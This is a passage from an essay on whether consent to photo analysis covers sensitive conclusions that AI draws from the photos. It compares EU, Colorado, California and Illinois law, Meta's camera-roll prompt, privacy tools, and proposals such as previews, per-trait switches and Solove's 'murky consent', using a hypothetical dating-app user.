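In late 2025 the European Commission came close to abandoning the Court's approach in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to noyb, which compared a leaked internal draft with the existing text, Article 9 would have covered only data that "directly reveals" a trait "in relation to a specific data subject". The Commission's reasoning, set out in a recital, was that there was no significant risk when someone could infer a person's health or sexual orientation only by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction, or when the information did not concern a particular person "with certainty". In noyb's view the Commission had copied the wording of the Lithuanian judgment and reversed it. The requirement of certainty would also have overridden the pharmacy ruling.

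Under that draft, most image inference would have lost its special protection. The medicine box does not directly reveal Mara's illness, and it might not relate to her. Yet if she typed "I have epilepsy" into her profile, that would be protected. noyb calls this result illogical, because people who disclose a condition would get more protection than people who conceal it. The contrast is weaker for people who disclose publicly, since Article 9 already has an exception for data they have manifestly made public. It still holds between someone who tells only a company and someone who says nothing.

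noyb's example of the harm is a woman who lost a child during pregnancy. She had never mentioned the pregnancy online, but advertising systems deduced it, and went on showing her products for a child of the age hers would have been. In another of its examples, the Austrian postal service used location and other data to deduce which party people were likely to vote for, and sold the addresses for that party's advertising. It ended up paying a penalty of €16 million. This is Mainz's example of Tim and the pickup truck on a national scale, with the results for sale.

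The Commission's proposal, published on 19 November 2025, left the definition of special category data unchanged (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The next day, EDPB chair Anu Talus said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The proposal did keep two new exceptions to Article 9. One lets companies use biometric data to verify someone's identity when that person alone controls the data or the key to them. It wouldn't cover scoring a face for personality, which verifies nothing. The other concerns sensitive data left over in AI systems, and it bears directly on Mara's app. The Council of the EU text of February 2026 sets out how it would work:

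1. The company takes effective measures to avoid processing sensitive data, throughout the life of the AI system.
2. If it finds such data anyway, it removes them.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for instance because the company would have to re-engineer the model, it must stop the system from using the data to produce outputs and keep them from third parties.

The exception does not apply when the company needs the sensitive data for its purpose. According to a separate Council of the EU paper, it is for companies that do not aim to process such data. A company might therefore be able to rely on it if its model happened to produce "epilepsy" while describing a selfie and the company then discarded the word. If the company instead used the word to choose Mara's matches, it would need her explicit consent or another existing exception.

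Later negotiations may have reduced even the first company's protection. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a revised draft in which the exception would not cover data collected through prompts, the inputs people give an AI system. It is unclear whether a photo library counts as a prompt when an app passes it to a model.

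The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification of the rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training and biometric verification. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Talks in Parliament have since paused because of a split in the largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The Council and Parliament must both agree to the final law, so the Court's broad reading stands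 for now.

### Colorado's separate consent for inferences

Colorado comes closer than any of these European texts to writing the third premise into law. Its privacy rules, which the state's attorney general adopted in 2023, define a "sensitive data inference" as a conclusion that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate someone's ethnic origin, religion, health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of deducing someone's religion from location data that show a visit to a mosque. The company generally needs consent for the inference, even if it already had permission to use the location data.

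A company can do without consent for people over 13 if it meets four conditions:

- The purpose of the inference would be obvious to a reasonable person, given the context and that person's relationship with the company.
- The company permanently deletes the inference and the personal data behind it within 24 hours of collecting the data or finishing the processing, whichever comes first.
- It does not share either of them with anyone, including affiliates and the contractors that process data for it.
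- It uses them only for the purpose that it disclosed.

This resembles the distinction between making an inference and recording it. A company may draw a sensitive conclusion if it soon deletes the conclusion and the data behind it. Mara's app would fail every one of Colorado's conditions. It stores "probable epilepsy" for use in matching, and nobody would think it obvious that an app for choosing flattering photos collects information about her health.

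Even an app that handled data more carefully would find the exception hard to use for photos. If the user adds the selfie to her profile, the company keeps the picture from which it drew the inference, so it has not deleted the underlying data. Many apps also send photos to an outside AI provider, as Tinder does with some of them. A company that did this while inferring illnesses could not claim the exception, however quickly both firms deleted the results. Analysis done entirely on the phone may avoid the difficulty, since the company never receives the data.

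The definition has a loophole because it covers only inferences that a company uses to indicate a protected trait. If Mara's app stored the medicine box as one of several hundred numbers summarising her lifestyle and matched her on those numbers, the company could argue that none of them indicates an illness, even though the matches might be the same. noyb raised a similar worry about the leaked EU draft, since a system can group people by correlation without listing who is pregnant or gay.

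Colorado's list of traits is also short. It omits politics, income and relationship status, so it doesn't cover the separation. The emotional stability score would count only if the company used it to indicate a mental health condition.

### California's right to see the inference

California's consumer privacy act, by contrast, covers far more inferences and requires much less of the company. It defines personal information to include inferences a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer", reflecting characteristics such as preferences, behaviour and "psychological trends". That describes Mara's emotional stability score almost exactly, and the separation and the epilepsy also fit. According to the IAPP, the state's authorities have concluded that a business must disclose such inferences to people who ask, even when it derived them from public information.

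Although people can see these inferences, a business in California does not normally need an adult's consent before drawing them. People can tell a business to use their sensitive information, including health information, only for certain purposes, such as providing the service they asked for. The act exempts sensitive information that a business does not use to infer characteristics about people, so this right mainly concerns inferences. But Mara has to exercise it herself after the company has drawn the inference, and the company may reply that matching is the service she asked for.

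Mara might also be unable to have the record deleted. The act lets people correct inaccurate information a business holds about them, but the right to deletion covers only information collected "from" them. If the flatmate is the one with epilepsy, Mara can have the label corrected. If the label is right, the company can argue that it produced the conclusion itself rather than collecting it from her. O'Neill wanted people to be able to check that what happens is what they agreed to. California lets Mara check what happened, but it didn't require her agreement.

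Someone who sues over an inference in an American court must also show a concrete injury. Grant argues in *Your Digital Doppelgänger* that judges recognise one more easily when information has leaked or had a visible effect. If Mara's app shows her to fewer people because of her supposed epilepsy, it discloses nothing, and she will notice only a quiet month. Grant finds an exception in biometric cases, where courts have accepted that making a faceprint can count as an injury even if nobody uses it further.

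### Illinois and faces without names

Those cases come mostly from Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The company must also explain in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it. Since 2024, an electronic signature has been enough for the release. The law excludes photographs themselves, so the release concerns only what a company makes from a photo. To that extent, Illinois treats the analysis as a separate act.

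*Zellmer v. Meta*, a June 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows how little of the analysis this covers. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's tag-suggestion feature turned each face in a new photo into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and compared it with stored templates of users who had the feature switched on. Facebook had no template of Zellmer. He argued that it needed a release from him before it made the signature.

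The Ninth Circuit accepted that the Illinois law protects people who have no account. But it held that the law covers only data that can identify someone, and Zellmer lost because he had not shown that Facebook could identify him or anyone else from a signature alone. The ruling does not bind Illinois courts because the Ninth Circuit is a federal court applying state law, so they could read the statute differently.

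Illinois law doesn't cover the image itself, and after *Zellmer* it may not cover measurements taken from it either. A shop camera that guesses customers' age or temperament, and keeps no measurements that could identify an individual, therefore probably needs no release in the state. Canada's commissioners were stricter about the mall maps, where they counted even a fleeting image as personal information.

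The reasoning also helps a company that knows whose face it is analysing. To find pictures of Mara, her app probably makes a template that can identify her, and Illinois requires her signed release for that step. To score her character, the app could use a network that takes in a cropped face and returns a single number. Thousands of people share that number, so it cannot identify her, although the company files it under her name. Illinois may therefore require nothing before the company judges her character from her face, even though that is more intimate than recognising her.

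Other privacy laws have the same limit in a milder form, because they give rights only to people whom a company has identified or could identify. In an article for the IAPP, Dickey describes a hypothetical wearable device whose user, Alice, agrees to share her health data. A model uses her data to find raised cancer risks in her postcode, and her neighbour Bob then faces closer insurance checks. Bob never used the device, so nobody sends him a notice. In another example, a smart home assistant hears a user's spouse come in late every night and starts to recommend supplements for insomnia, without ever knowing who the spouse is. Colorado's rules require companies to disclose the sensitive inferences they make, but a company cannot disclose them to someone it has not identified.

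Extending the laws to unidentified people would be complicated. To tell Mara's flatmate that it had inferred her epilepsy, the company would need her name and contact details, so it would have to learn more about her. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) argues that the usual rights to access, correct and delete records are a poor fit for models in any case, because the threat to people comes from a model's ability to infer, which is spread across its parameters and can remain after a company has deleted every record.

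### Mara's three inferences under each rule

The table assumes that the law in question applies to Mara, and that the app records each inference in her account and uses it to choose her matches. It omits the EU's bans on some uses of AI.

| | Epilepsy, from the medicine box | Recent separation, from many photos | Emotional stability, from her face |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Health data, even if the guess is wrong; explicit consent in practice | Not sensitive itself, but the photos may reveal her sexual orientation | Personal data, probably not sensitive |
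| Colorado | Sensitive data inference; consent needed | Probably outside the list | Outside the list, unless used to indicate a mental health condition |
| California | Personal and sensitive; she can see it and limit some uses | Personal; she can see it | Personal; she can see it |
| Illinois | Not covered | Release needed if the app tracks her boyfriend by his face, and from him | Release needed only for face data that could identify her |

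Epilepsy is the only inference for which any of these laws clearly requires consent to the conclusion itself, and it is the one Mara could most easily have foreseen. She had little chance of foreseeing a personality score inferred from her face, and the strongest right any of these laws gives over that score is California's right to see it afterwards. The mismatch arises because legislators list sensitive subjects, whereas the argument from unforeseeability depends on how a system reaches its conclusions. A list has practical advantages, since a company can check its records for the word "epilepsy" more easily than it can judge what its users might have imagined. But it gives no extra protection to traits that nobody thought to include, and a system that finds new correlations can keep inferring such traits.

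## Whether better notice could make consent informed

Better notice has limits as a way to make consent informed. People rarely read notices, a notice short enough to read leaves out things that matter, and nobody can describe an inference that no system can make yet. California lets Mara see her emotional stability score only after the app has calculated it. Telling her beforehand seems an obvious improvement, but these limits would remain. They also apply to the clearer explanations that Canada's regulators accepted from TikTok as the remedy for adults, and to the EDPB's position that companies should word their requests so that an average person understands them. Both approaches rely on the assumption that someone who receives a good enough notice will know what she is allowing.

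### Why notices fail

In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would spend more than 200 hours a year reading the privacy policies of the websites she visited, if she read each one once. Many people skip them. In an experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to sign up for a made-up social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that demanded their first-born child as payment. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading a privacy policy.

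A pop-up is much shorter than a policy, and Mara probably did read the sentence above "Allow". But shortening a notice creates its own problem, which Helen Nissenbaum called the transparency paradox in 2011. People cannot understand a notice that sets out every flow of data with its conditions and exceptions, but a summary drops the details that might change their minds, such as who receives the data and what they do with it. *From Defense to Advocacy* (Wei, Carney and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar dilemma from Daniel Solove, in which companies face legal pressure to be exhaustive while readers need them to be brief.

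The paradox is weaker if a notice only has to cover what would surprise people. Mara doesn't need to read that a photo app looks at photos. "We may work out from your pictures whether you are ill" is eleven words long and contains what she would most want to know. But the company chooses which surprises to mention, and it earns more if she agrees.

Changing the length of a notice doesn't help when nobody knows what to put in it. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, which is mainly about AI that generates content, divide this into a problem of scope and a problem of time. The problem of scope is that people cannot foresee everything they are agreeing to. A voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks cannot foresee everything the resulting model might say in that voice. People also cannot foresee everything software might infer from their photos. For example,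 software turned out to be able to tell a patient's sex from a retinal scan. The problem of time is that the system keeps changing after the person has agreed, so even consent that was well informed at the start covers less and less of what the company does.

More disclosure can therefore make people more likely to read and understand what the company knows, but the company can only admit that there are things it doesn't know. The company could honestly write, "Future versions may draw conclusions that we cannot predict," and Dougherty allows that people can accept some risks they cannot describe. However, Mara could not use that sentence to decide whether a better profile picture was worth the risk.

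### Facebook's camera-roll prompt

In June 2025, some Facebook users who tried to post a Story saw a pop-up offering "cloud processing". According to AppleInsider's *Meta wants to upload every photo you have to its cloud*, Meta said it would select pictures from the phone's camera roll, based on information like time, location or themes, and upload them to its servers "on an ongoing basis". It would then suggest ideas such as collages, recaps, AI restyling, or collections on themes like birthdays and graduations. Digital Camera World's *If the Facebook app wants Meta’s AI to access my iPhone's camera* quotes Meta's promises on the same screen that only the user would see the suggestions and that it would not use the media to target advertisements.

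The screen also told users that tapping "Allow" meant agreeing to Meta's AI terms. Hyperallergic's *New Meta AI Feature Raises Photo Privacy Concerns* quotes a further line stating that Meta AI could analyse "media and facial features" and that Meta would use information like the date and the "presence of people or objects".

Meta's notice was decent. It was short, mentioned faces and appeared on the screen where people decided, whereas Cadillac Fairview had buried its disclosure 2,300 words into a policy. But the linked terms changed what people were agreeing to. They let Meta "retain and use" personal information, according to Digital Camera World, and use it to improve its AI, according to Hyperallergic. Malwarebytes found that Meta also reserved the right to have people review content, sometimes through outside contractors. Meta promised that only the user would see the suggestions, but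 this did not rule out a contractor seeing the photos. Meta denied training its AI on these photos, but it would not tell The Verge whether it might do so later, or what rights it would hold over the pictures, according to a copy of the report on Storyfa. This was the position in summer 2025. Meta shortened its AI terms in spring 2026, so some of these clauses may have changed.

The quoted wording describes what Meta would look at and what the user would receive, but the only conclusions it mentions in between are harmless ones like "this is a graduation". A box of levetiracetam is an object, so on a literal reading, a user who agreed to let Meta use the "presence of people or objects" agreed to let it use the box. Millum and Bromwich would ask what both sides took "objects" to cover in that setting, and next to an offer of birthday collages, most people would think of cakes. The promise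 about advertising has a similar gap, because it covers "media", and a stored note that someone is probably ill is arguably not media. A user could therefore read the whole screen carefully and still not know whether Meta might infer illnesses from camera rolls, though none of this shows that it does.

Unlike Mara's single scan, the prompt is also open-ended. Someone who taps "Allow" once gives access to photos she has not taken yet, for analysis by models that Meta has not built yet.

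BusinessGhana's *Facebook is asking to do this to your photos* describes two Facebook settings, one for suggesting photos from the camera roll as people browse and another for cloud processing, which users had to turn on. On 14 November 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million over the suggestions on Android phones. ABC News' *Meta fined $887M in Italy over Android gallery photos, videos on Facebook* (2026) reports that the feature was on by default, and that Facebook used one gallery permission for several functions with different purposes. Bradbury (2026), in *Facebook may have access to your entire photo gallery*, quotes the regulator's complaint that the only explanation before the request was the phrase "enable other features". The regulator added that users could not check which information Facebook was using, and that the violation was continuing for some of them.

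Meta must turn the feature off by default within 60 days and ask for consent separately, according to Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026). It must also explain the feature's purpose, its access to the gallery, and how to disable it. Meta says the feature works only if users have given the app permission on their phones, and that they can change this permission. It plans to appeal and calls the fine "disproportionate", according to CNA's *Italy fines Meta US$887 million over Android users' data access* (2026).

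The order would give Italians a much better notice, but the reported list of things the notice must explain does not include inferences. This omission follows from the law the regulator applied, which protects the phone itself and requires informed consent for reading files from it, even if the data never leave the phone.

### Warning people when an app asks for access

The permission request users see most often comes from the phone's operating system. On Android, it names what the app wants, such as photos, and developers don't have to give a reason. Apple requires a reason and rejects apps that don't supply one, but according to Radway and colleagues, developers mostly use it to describe the benefits of sharing. The researchers recommend that every phone require a reason and that the request also state the consequences for privacy. In their example, when an app asks for location, the phone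 could add to the app's text that the company will probably be able to work out where the user lives and works.

For photos, the phone could warn that pictures may reveal health, finances, relationships and beliefs, including through details in the background. This would help Mara a lot, because she never thought of the scan as a way to find out whether she was ill, and one sentence would have told her it might be. The warning would come from Apple or Google, so users would see it even if the dating company had avoided testing its system or didn't want to admit what it knew.

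A warning about what photos *can* reveal has to appear for every app that asks for access to them. An app that prints holiday pictures would show the same warning as one that profiles its users, and people would soon learn to ignore both. Apple and Google can't easily limit the warning to apps that profile their users, because they can't see what a company does with data on its own servers and rely on what developers declare.

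The Priva-See study gives some evidence about how much a general warning achieves. Before granting access, participants watched a video warning that the inferences might be sensitive or wrong. Some were still surprised by what the app inferred. About half of the eligible people recruited never took part, and a few may have dropped out because of the warnings, which would mean that the warnings worked. Participants gave their first comfort ratings before they saw the video, so part of the later fall in comfort may be due to the warning rather than the inferences, and the study can't separate the two effects.

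Radway and colleagues also suggest that phones check photos as people take them and flag sensitive ones, such as a picture of a medical bill, so that the owner can move them to a hidden folder. This would make refusing easier, since Mara could hide one selfie and share the rest. They would also like phones to log which photos an app opened, because Apple's current report shows only that the app used the photo library. A log would help Mara catch an app that went through everything when it needed three pictures, but she still wouldn't know what the app had inferred.

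### Tools that show the clues in a photo

VeilLens, the system that Jin and colleagues built, starts from a photo and shows its owner what gives her away. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model lists the clues in the picture that support a sensitive conclusion, with a short reason for each.
2. Other models find each clue in the image and mark its outline.
3. The user decides how much she is willing to reveal, for instance her city but not her street, and accepts or rejects a proposed edit for each clue. An image generator then paints over the ones she accepts.
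4. The model examines the edited picture and looks for anything it missed.

The 25 people who reviewed Jin and colleagues' example photos gave an average rating of 5.69 out of 7 to the statement that the highlighting helped them see why an image was sensitive, and 5.77 to the statement that they understood why the tool had changed it. They preferred the edited picture in 106 of 150 choices. The study shows that people like such explanations and feel they understand them. It did not test whether they could then predict what a system would infer, because nobody had to find the clues in a new photo or in their own.

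The benchmark results show how incomplete a list of clues can be. Before any editing, the attacking model located 29 of 100 street scenes to within a kilometre. After VeilLens painted over the clues it found in a first round, the model still located 13. A second round reduced this to 8 and a third to 5. Someone who looked at the first set of highlights could reasonably have thought she knew what gave the location away, but she would have been wrong for about one picture in eight.

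VeilLens could outline the medicine box and explain that the drug treats epilepsy, but it suits Mara's other two inferences badly. It examines one picture at a time, so it cannot detect that a man has stopped appearing, and her personality score has no clue that it could outline. Jin and colleagues name longer sequences of photos as future work. They built VeilLens for pictures that people are about to post, and they don't claim that it protects anyone from a platform with privileged access, which is roughly the position of an app that has the whole camera roll. The standard version also sends photos to an outside company's model, so Mara would have to let one company look for her secrets to learn what another might find. A model running on her own equipment would avoid this.

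### Agents that look for hidden inferences

Wei and colleagues propose a "privacy advocacy agent" that would run on the user's own device and work only for her. One model would play an attacker who keeps asking questions about the user, and another would answer as helpfully as it can from what she has shared or is about to share. After many rounds, the agent would tell her what others could conclude about her. She could then hold something back, share more to correct a bad impression, or go ahead. The question would change from whether she agrees to share X to "Do you want to be modeled as Y based on X?"

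That is very nearly the question O'Neill's account of consent requires, because it shows the person the more specific description. Mara would see "epilepsy, based on this selfie" and could no longer say she had thought only of flattering pictures.

The agent is so far only a proposal, and Wei and colleagues list its dangers. Companies may respond by changing how they make inferences, people who are less comfortable with technology may get little from it, and users may believe that seeing an inference gives them control over it. The agent also reports what some system could conclude, so Mara would still not know what the dating company does. An attacker that keeps querying 4,000 photos will produce hundreds of possible inferences. If the agent shows them all, the list will go unread, as long notices do. If it selects, it needs to know which ones she would mind, so she would have to tell it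 her secrets, though they would stay on her phone.

The agent would also miss the inference she is least able to foresee. It can read a label as well as the company can, but to predict her emotional stability score, it would need the company's classifier or the strangers' questionnaires used to train that classifier.

If Mara tells her own agent that she doesn't mind being modelled as epileptic, she has not given the company permission, because it hasn't asked her or heard her answer. The agent can prepare her to give informed consent, but the company still has to request it.

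### Asking about an inference before making it

Suppose the company wants to ask Mara about epilepsy by name. It can't show everyone a list of every condition that a photo might reveal. If it asks only the people whose photos suggest epilepsy, it has to analyse the photos to find them, so the system has already made the inference by the time the question appears. If it instead asks first and in general terms, "May we draw conclusions about your health?", Mara has to decide without knowing what those conclusions would be.

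If every inference needed permission in advance, no specific request could be proper. The narrower version of the third premise is easier to satisfy because it requires permission only to record or use the trait. The system may then infer the trait, show Mara the result, and delete it if she says no, as long as nobody else learns the result in the meantime. Radway and colleagues recommend something similar, in which the phone would preview the inferences before the user grants access, ideally without sending any data off the device.

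Previews are the most informative of the proposed repairs, but they have problems that the others don't. The first is that a preview may leave out some of what the company finds. Radway and colleagues ran their own analysis of ten photos and some text on a cluster of eight specialised chips. A phone would have to use a much smaller model on 4,000 pictures, and if the company's model is better, the preview will be incomplete. Mara would then consent based on a list that was too short, which she would have more reason to trust than a vague notice. The company could avoid this by running both the preview and the real analysis on the phone with the same model, and accepting that model's limits.

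A preview may also show people things they did not want to know. Mara already knows whether she has epilepsy, but the man in Munch and Mainz's holiday photo did not know that he had early skin cancer. A preview would show him that conclusion, which might be wrong, while he was choosing a profile picture. O'Neill's point about genetic tests applies here. Someone who agrees to see what his photos reveal has not agreed to receive bad news. The app could first ask whether he wants to see conclusions about his health, but that question would again be in general terms.

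The flatmate is the most exposed. If the medicine is hers, Mara would learn from the preview on her phone that someone in the kitchen probably has epilepsy, which she may not have known. A procedure meant to protect Mara's consent would have disclosed her flatmate's illness to the one person who lives with her. Previews could leave out anything that might concern someone else, but the system often can't determine whose medicine it has found.

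### Separate permission for each kind of trait

Asking for consent in general terms is more attractive when the terms are narrower than "analyse". Radway and colleagues propose that people consent to sensitive inferences separately from consenting to access to the raw data. Colorado already requires this for its list of traits, and a company could extend the list and offer separate switches for health, relationships and personality.

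Each of these switches covers a kind of conclusion, whatever method the system uses to reach it. Mara would not have to know that a model can score her personality from her face or detect a boyfriend's absence from her photos. She would only have to decide whether she wants a dating app to draw conclusions about her personality or her relationships, and she can do that without a preview. If she turned on the switch for health, she would have allowed the app to infer epilepsy even if nobody had mentioned it, much as a patient who took "needle" to mean any medical needle has agreed to a gun needle. The switches fail only for traits that fit none of the headings. For example, a system might learn to score how easily people give in to pressure, and few designers would think to offer a switch for that.

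Everyone gets the same questions, so being asked reveals nothing about a person, but refusing might. In an example with invented figures, 50 of 1,000 users have an illness that shows in their photos. If 40 of them refuse the switch for health inferences, and 285 of the other 950 users also refuse it, then 40 of the 325 people who refused are ill. Refusing therefore raises the estimated chance that a user is ill from 5% to about 12%. The company can prevent this by leaving every switch off until someone turns it on, because people who want to hide an illness then look the same as people who never opened the settings.

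The larger problem is the number of requests. Someone with 20 apps that read her photos and six switches in each has 120 decisions to make. If every app asked again twice a year because its model had changed, she would face 240 requests a year. At ten seconds each, they would take 40 minutes, far less than the 200 hours that McDonald and Cranor estimated. But in ten seconds she could do little more than tap a button, without thinking about what an app might do with information about her health. Thinking about each request for a minute would take four hours a year, and hardly anyone will do that.

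The phone could ask the six questions once and pass the answers to every app. That would make the burden bearable, but Mara could not give different apps different answers, and she might want a fitness app to know about her epilepsy and a dating app not to. The phone also controls only access to the photos, so once a company has them, it can pass on Mara's refusal but cannot enforce it.

### Asking again when the system changes

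Dynamic consent, which some biobanks use instead of broad consent, is the only repair aimed at inferences that nobody can predict, because it delays the request until someone can. Participants have an online account where they can see new uses of their samples, answer questions about them and change earlier choices. Mara's app could similarly ask her when its developers install a model that reads small print: "The new version can recognise medicines in your photos. May we use this to learn about your health?" She would then be deciding about an existing capability that the company has had the chance to test.

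Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that companies can go back to people in this way, because those deploying a model often lack access to its training data and can't tell whose consent to seek. That is a serious obstacle for a company that buys a model trained on millions of strangers' pictures, but a much smaller one for an app that Mara logs into, because the app can message her. It can't message her flatmate or her former boyfriend, so asking again does nothing for them.

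Withdrawing consent has the same limits. If Mara changes her mind, the company can quickly delete "epilepsy" from her account. But Pistilli and Trevelin point out that if it has also trained a model on her photos, removing her influence would mean retraining the model, at a cost few companies would accept for one person. An honest company would tell her, when asking for consent, which of her choices she can reverse.

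Asking again is meaningful only if developers notice that a new model infers something new and users reply. To notice, developers must test the model on realistic photos every time they change it, but a company that asks only about what it happens to discover has a reason not to look. Most users will not reply. If the company treats silence as agreement, it is back to notice with a way to opt out, and Mara leaves the message about medicines unopened, like the others. If it treats silence as refusal, it has to keep discarding the new conclusions for most of its users, and it will be tempted to repeat the question until they tap "Okay", as Bumble did.

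## Consent that permits less, backed by duties

Previews, separate switches and repeated requests all give Mara more to do. Solove argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that such efforts to make consent fully informed are bound to fail. He proposes that the law instead treat her tap on "Allow" as permitting fairly little, and that the company owe her duties when it acts on that permission.

### Why Solove calls most privacy consent a fiction

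The philosopher Heidi Hurd calls consent's power to make a wrongful act permissible "moral magic". Solove thinks privacy law gives companies this permission without real consent. Websites can easily tell whether a visitor opened the privacy notice and how long she stayed on the page, but American law doesn't require them to check before treating her silence as agreement. A click on "I agree" is better evidence than silence, though it doesn't show that she knew what it meant. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that requiring such a click next to the terms of a contract raised readership by only 1%.

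Solove also doubts that people agree freely, since companies write the terms, reserve the right to change them and design the screens. But the objection most relevant to Mara is that nobody can know enough to give informed consent. After more than 25 years of studying privacy, Solove cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge a single company, he would have to question its engineers, read its contracts with other firms, and examine its algorithms and their training data. Inference makes this harder, because companies analyse data to find what isn't obvious, and many algorithms look for patterns across thousands of people.

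This shows that people cannot weigh the long-term risks of sharing data. Whether their consent is still real depends on the standard for consent. Solove counts consent as meaningful only if the person can properly assess its harms and benefits, which is close to Faden and Beauchamp's demanding account. Millum and Bromwich don't require the person to understand the risks, so on their view Mara's consent to having flattering pictures chosen could be real.

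Solove nevertheless wants to keep consent. If the law disregarded every flawed choice, officials would have to decide how companies may use data in many situations, and would overrule people who gladly trade their data for a discount. He calls this the consent dilemma.

### A weak licence with four duties

The law usually treats consent as either present or absent. Solove proposes a middle category, "murky consent", which would cover most everyday uses of personal data. He argues that stricter formalities can make matters worse. Europeans click "accept" to get rid of cookie banners, which gives the company a record of express consent that may embolden it. A company that relies on people's failure to opt out knows that its position is weak.

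Murky consent gives the company a licence that is limited to what its purpose requires, and the person can revoke it. The company also has four duties:

1. It must obtain consent appropriately. When the risk is low, it may rely on people's failure to opt out. Riskier uses need an opt-in, and the riskiest need warnings or steps that slow people down. Trickery is never allowed.
2. It must not thwart people's reasonable expectations about how it will collect, use or disclose their data. If customers would not reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, it cannot gain permission by adding a line to its notice, even if they click to accept.
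3. It must be loyal, which means putting the person's interests before its own. Solove would strike out terms that make customers give up their right to sue, unless the alternative leaves them no worse off.
4. It must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to the person or to society. This depends on what the risk is for. People may accept the dangers of being a firefighter, but a small risk can be unreasonable if it brings no benefit.

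A company that wants to do something unexpected must obtain actual consent, which Solove expects to be "quite difficult", or find another legal basis.

The second duty and the argument about Mara both rely on unforeseeability, but the duty doesn't require anyone to establish what she understood when she tapped the button. It is enough that people in her position would not reasonably expect a photo picker to look for illnesses. Canada's regulators also consider reasonable expectations, but they require the company to ask openly when a use would be surprising. Solove thinks most people would click yes to that request too, so he doesn't treat the click as decisive.

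### Elvy's case for better consent

The law review that published Solove's article invited a response from Stacy-Ann Elvy, a law professor at the University of California, Davis. *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024) accepts much of Solove's criticism but is more hopeful about consent. Solove says contract law lacks the answers, but Elvy replies that some American judges now examine online agreements from the customer's point of view.

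Elvy's main example is *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), in which a federal court in New York considered whether customers of an internet provider had agreed to settle disputes by arbitration. The court put the burden of proof on the company and set out four questions, which Elvy adapts to privacy policies:

1. Did the user realise that using the service made her subject to the policy?
2. Did the design make the terms easy to find?
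3. Did the button or other means of agreeing obscure the important terms?
4. Did the company draw her attention to terms that would change what a reasonable person takes her privacy rights to be?

Mara's company fails the fourth test. Its screen mentioned flattering pictures, and she had no reason to think it also covered her health. Under Elvy's approach, a person can agree to some terms and not others, so Mara could have consented to photo selection without consenting to the epilepsy record.

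Solove would reach much the same result. He and Elvy would probably disagree if the company prominently disclosed that it infers illnesses and uses them to choose matches. Elvy thinks such a warning can make consent to an unexpected practice more meaningful. Solove doubts that warnings inform people, and cites an experiment by Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton in which simpler privacy disclosures had essentially no effect on comprehension. But simplifying a whole policy is different from pointing out its one alarming term, so the experiment doesn't show that Elvy's fourth test would fail.

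Elvy and Solove also disagree about risk. Elvy thinks a company that relies on consent should obtain valid consent whatever the level of risk, and finds it unclear what Solove would count as high risk. Risk is hard to judge with photos, because a system that scans them for sunsets seems harmless until someone installs a model that can read medicine labels. But if every harmless use needs rigorous consent, people will face the flood of requests that Solove wants to avoid.

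Elvy calls the difference between them "modest but important". Both want rules that go beyond consent, and in some cases Elvy would bar companies from using consent to justify harmful practices.

### What a loyal company would owe Mara

Solove's duty of loyalty draws on a wider debate about whether companies that hold people's data should be fiduciaries, meaning that the law would require them to act in the interests of the people who depend on them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating large digital companies as "information fiduciaries". Facebook and Google would owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, just as doctors and lawyers owe special duties to their patients and clients.

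Richards and Hartzog (2020), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, propose a narrower obligation. Companies would have to act in the best interests of people who expose their data to them, but only to the extent of that exposure. The duty would mainly prohibit companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with those interests. Mara's app would have to avoid using what her photos reveal against her, but it would have no general duty to look after her relationships or health.

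*The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) adds specific rules for collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation. Under the collection rule, a company holding Mara's pictures could take only the photos it needs. The personalisation rule would require it to choose matches for her benefit rather than to keep her swiping. The gatekeeping rule would stop it from handing her library to a facial recognition firm, as OkCupid did with its users' photos. The company also could not time its subscription offers for the month after her break-up, when she might be lonely enough to pay.

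A dating app also owes loyalty to its other users. Someone who wants to avoid newly separated people would benefit from a record of Mara's break-up, which she would rather the company did not keep. Richards and Hartzog acknowledge that loyalties can conflict and think the law can deal with this as it has in related areas. Their limit on the duty helps here because the other user exposed his own data to the company, so its duty to him doesn't entitle him to conclusions drawn from Mara's photos.

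The same limit leaves out Mara's flatmate, who has never trusted the company with anything. Solove's version is broader, because he thinks organisations should be fiduciaries of the people whose data they process. On that view, the company owes the flatmate loyalty as soon as it records her epilepsy.

### The objection about shareholders

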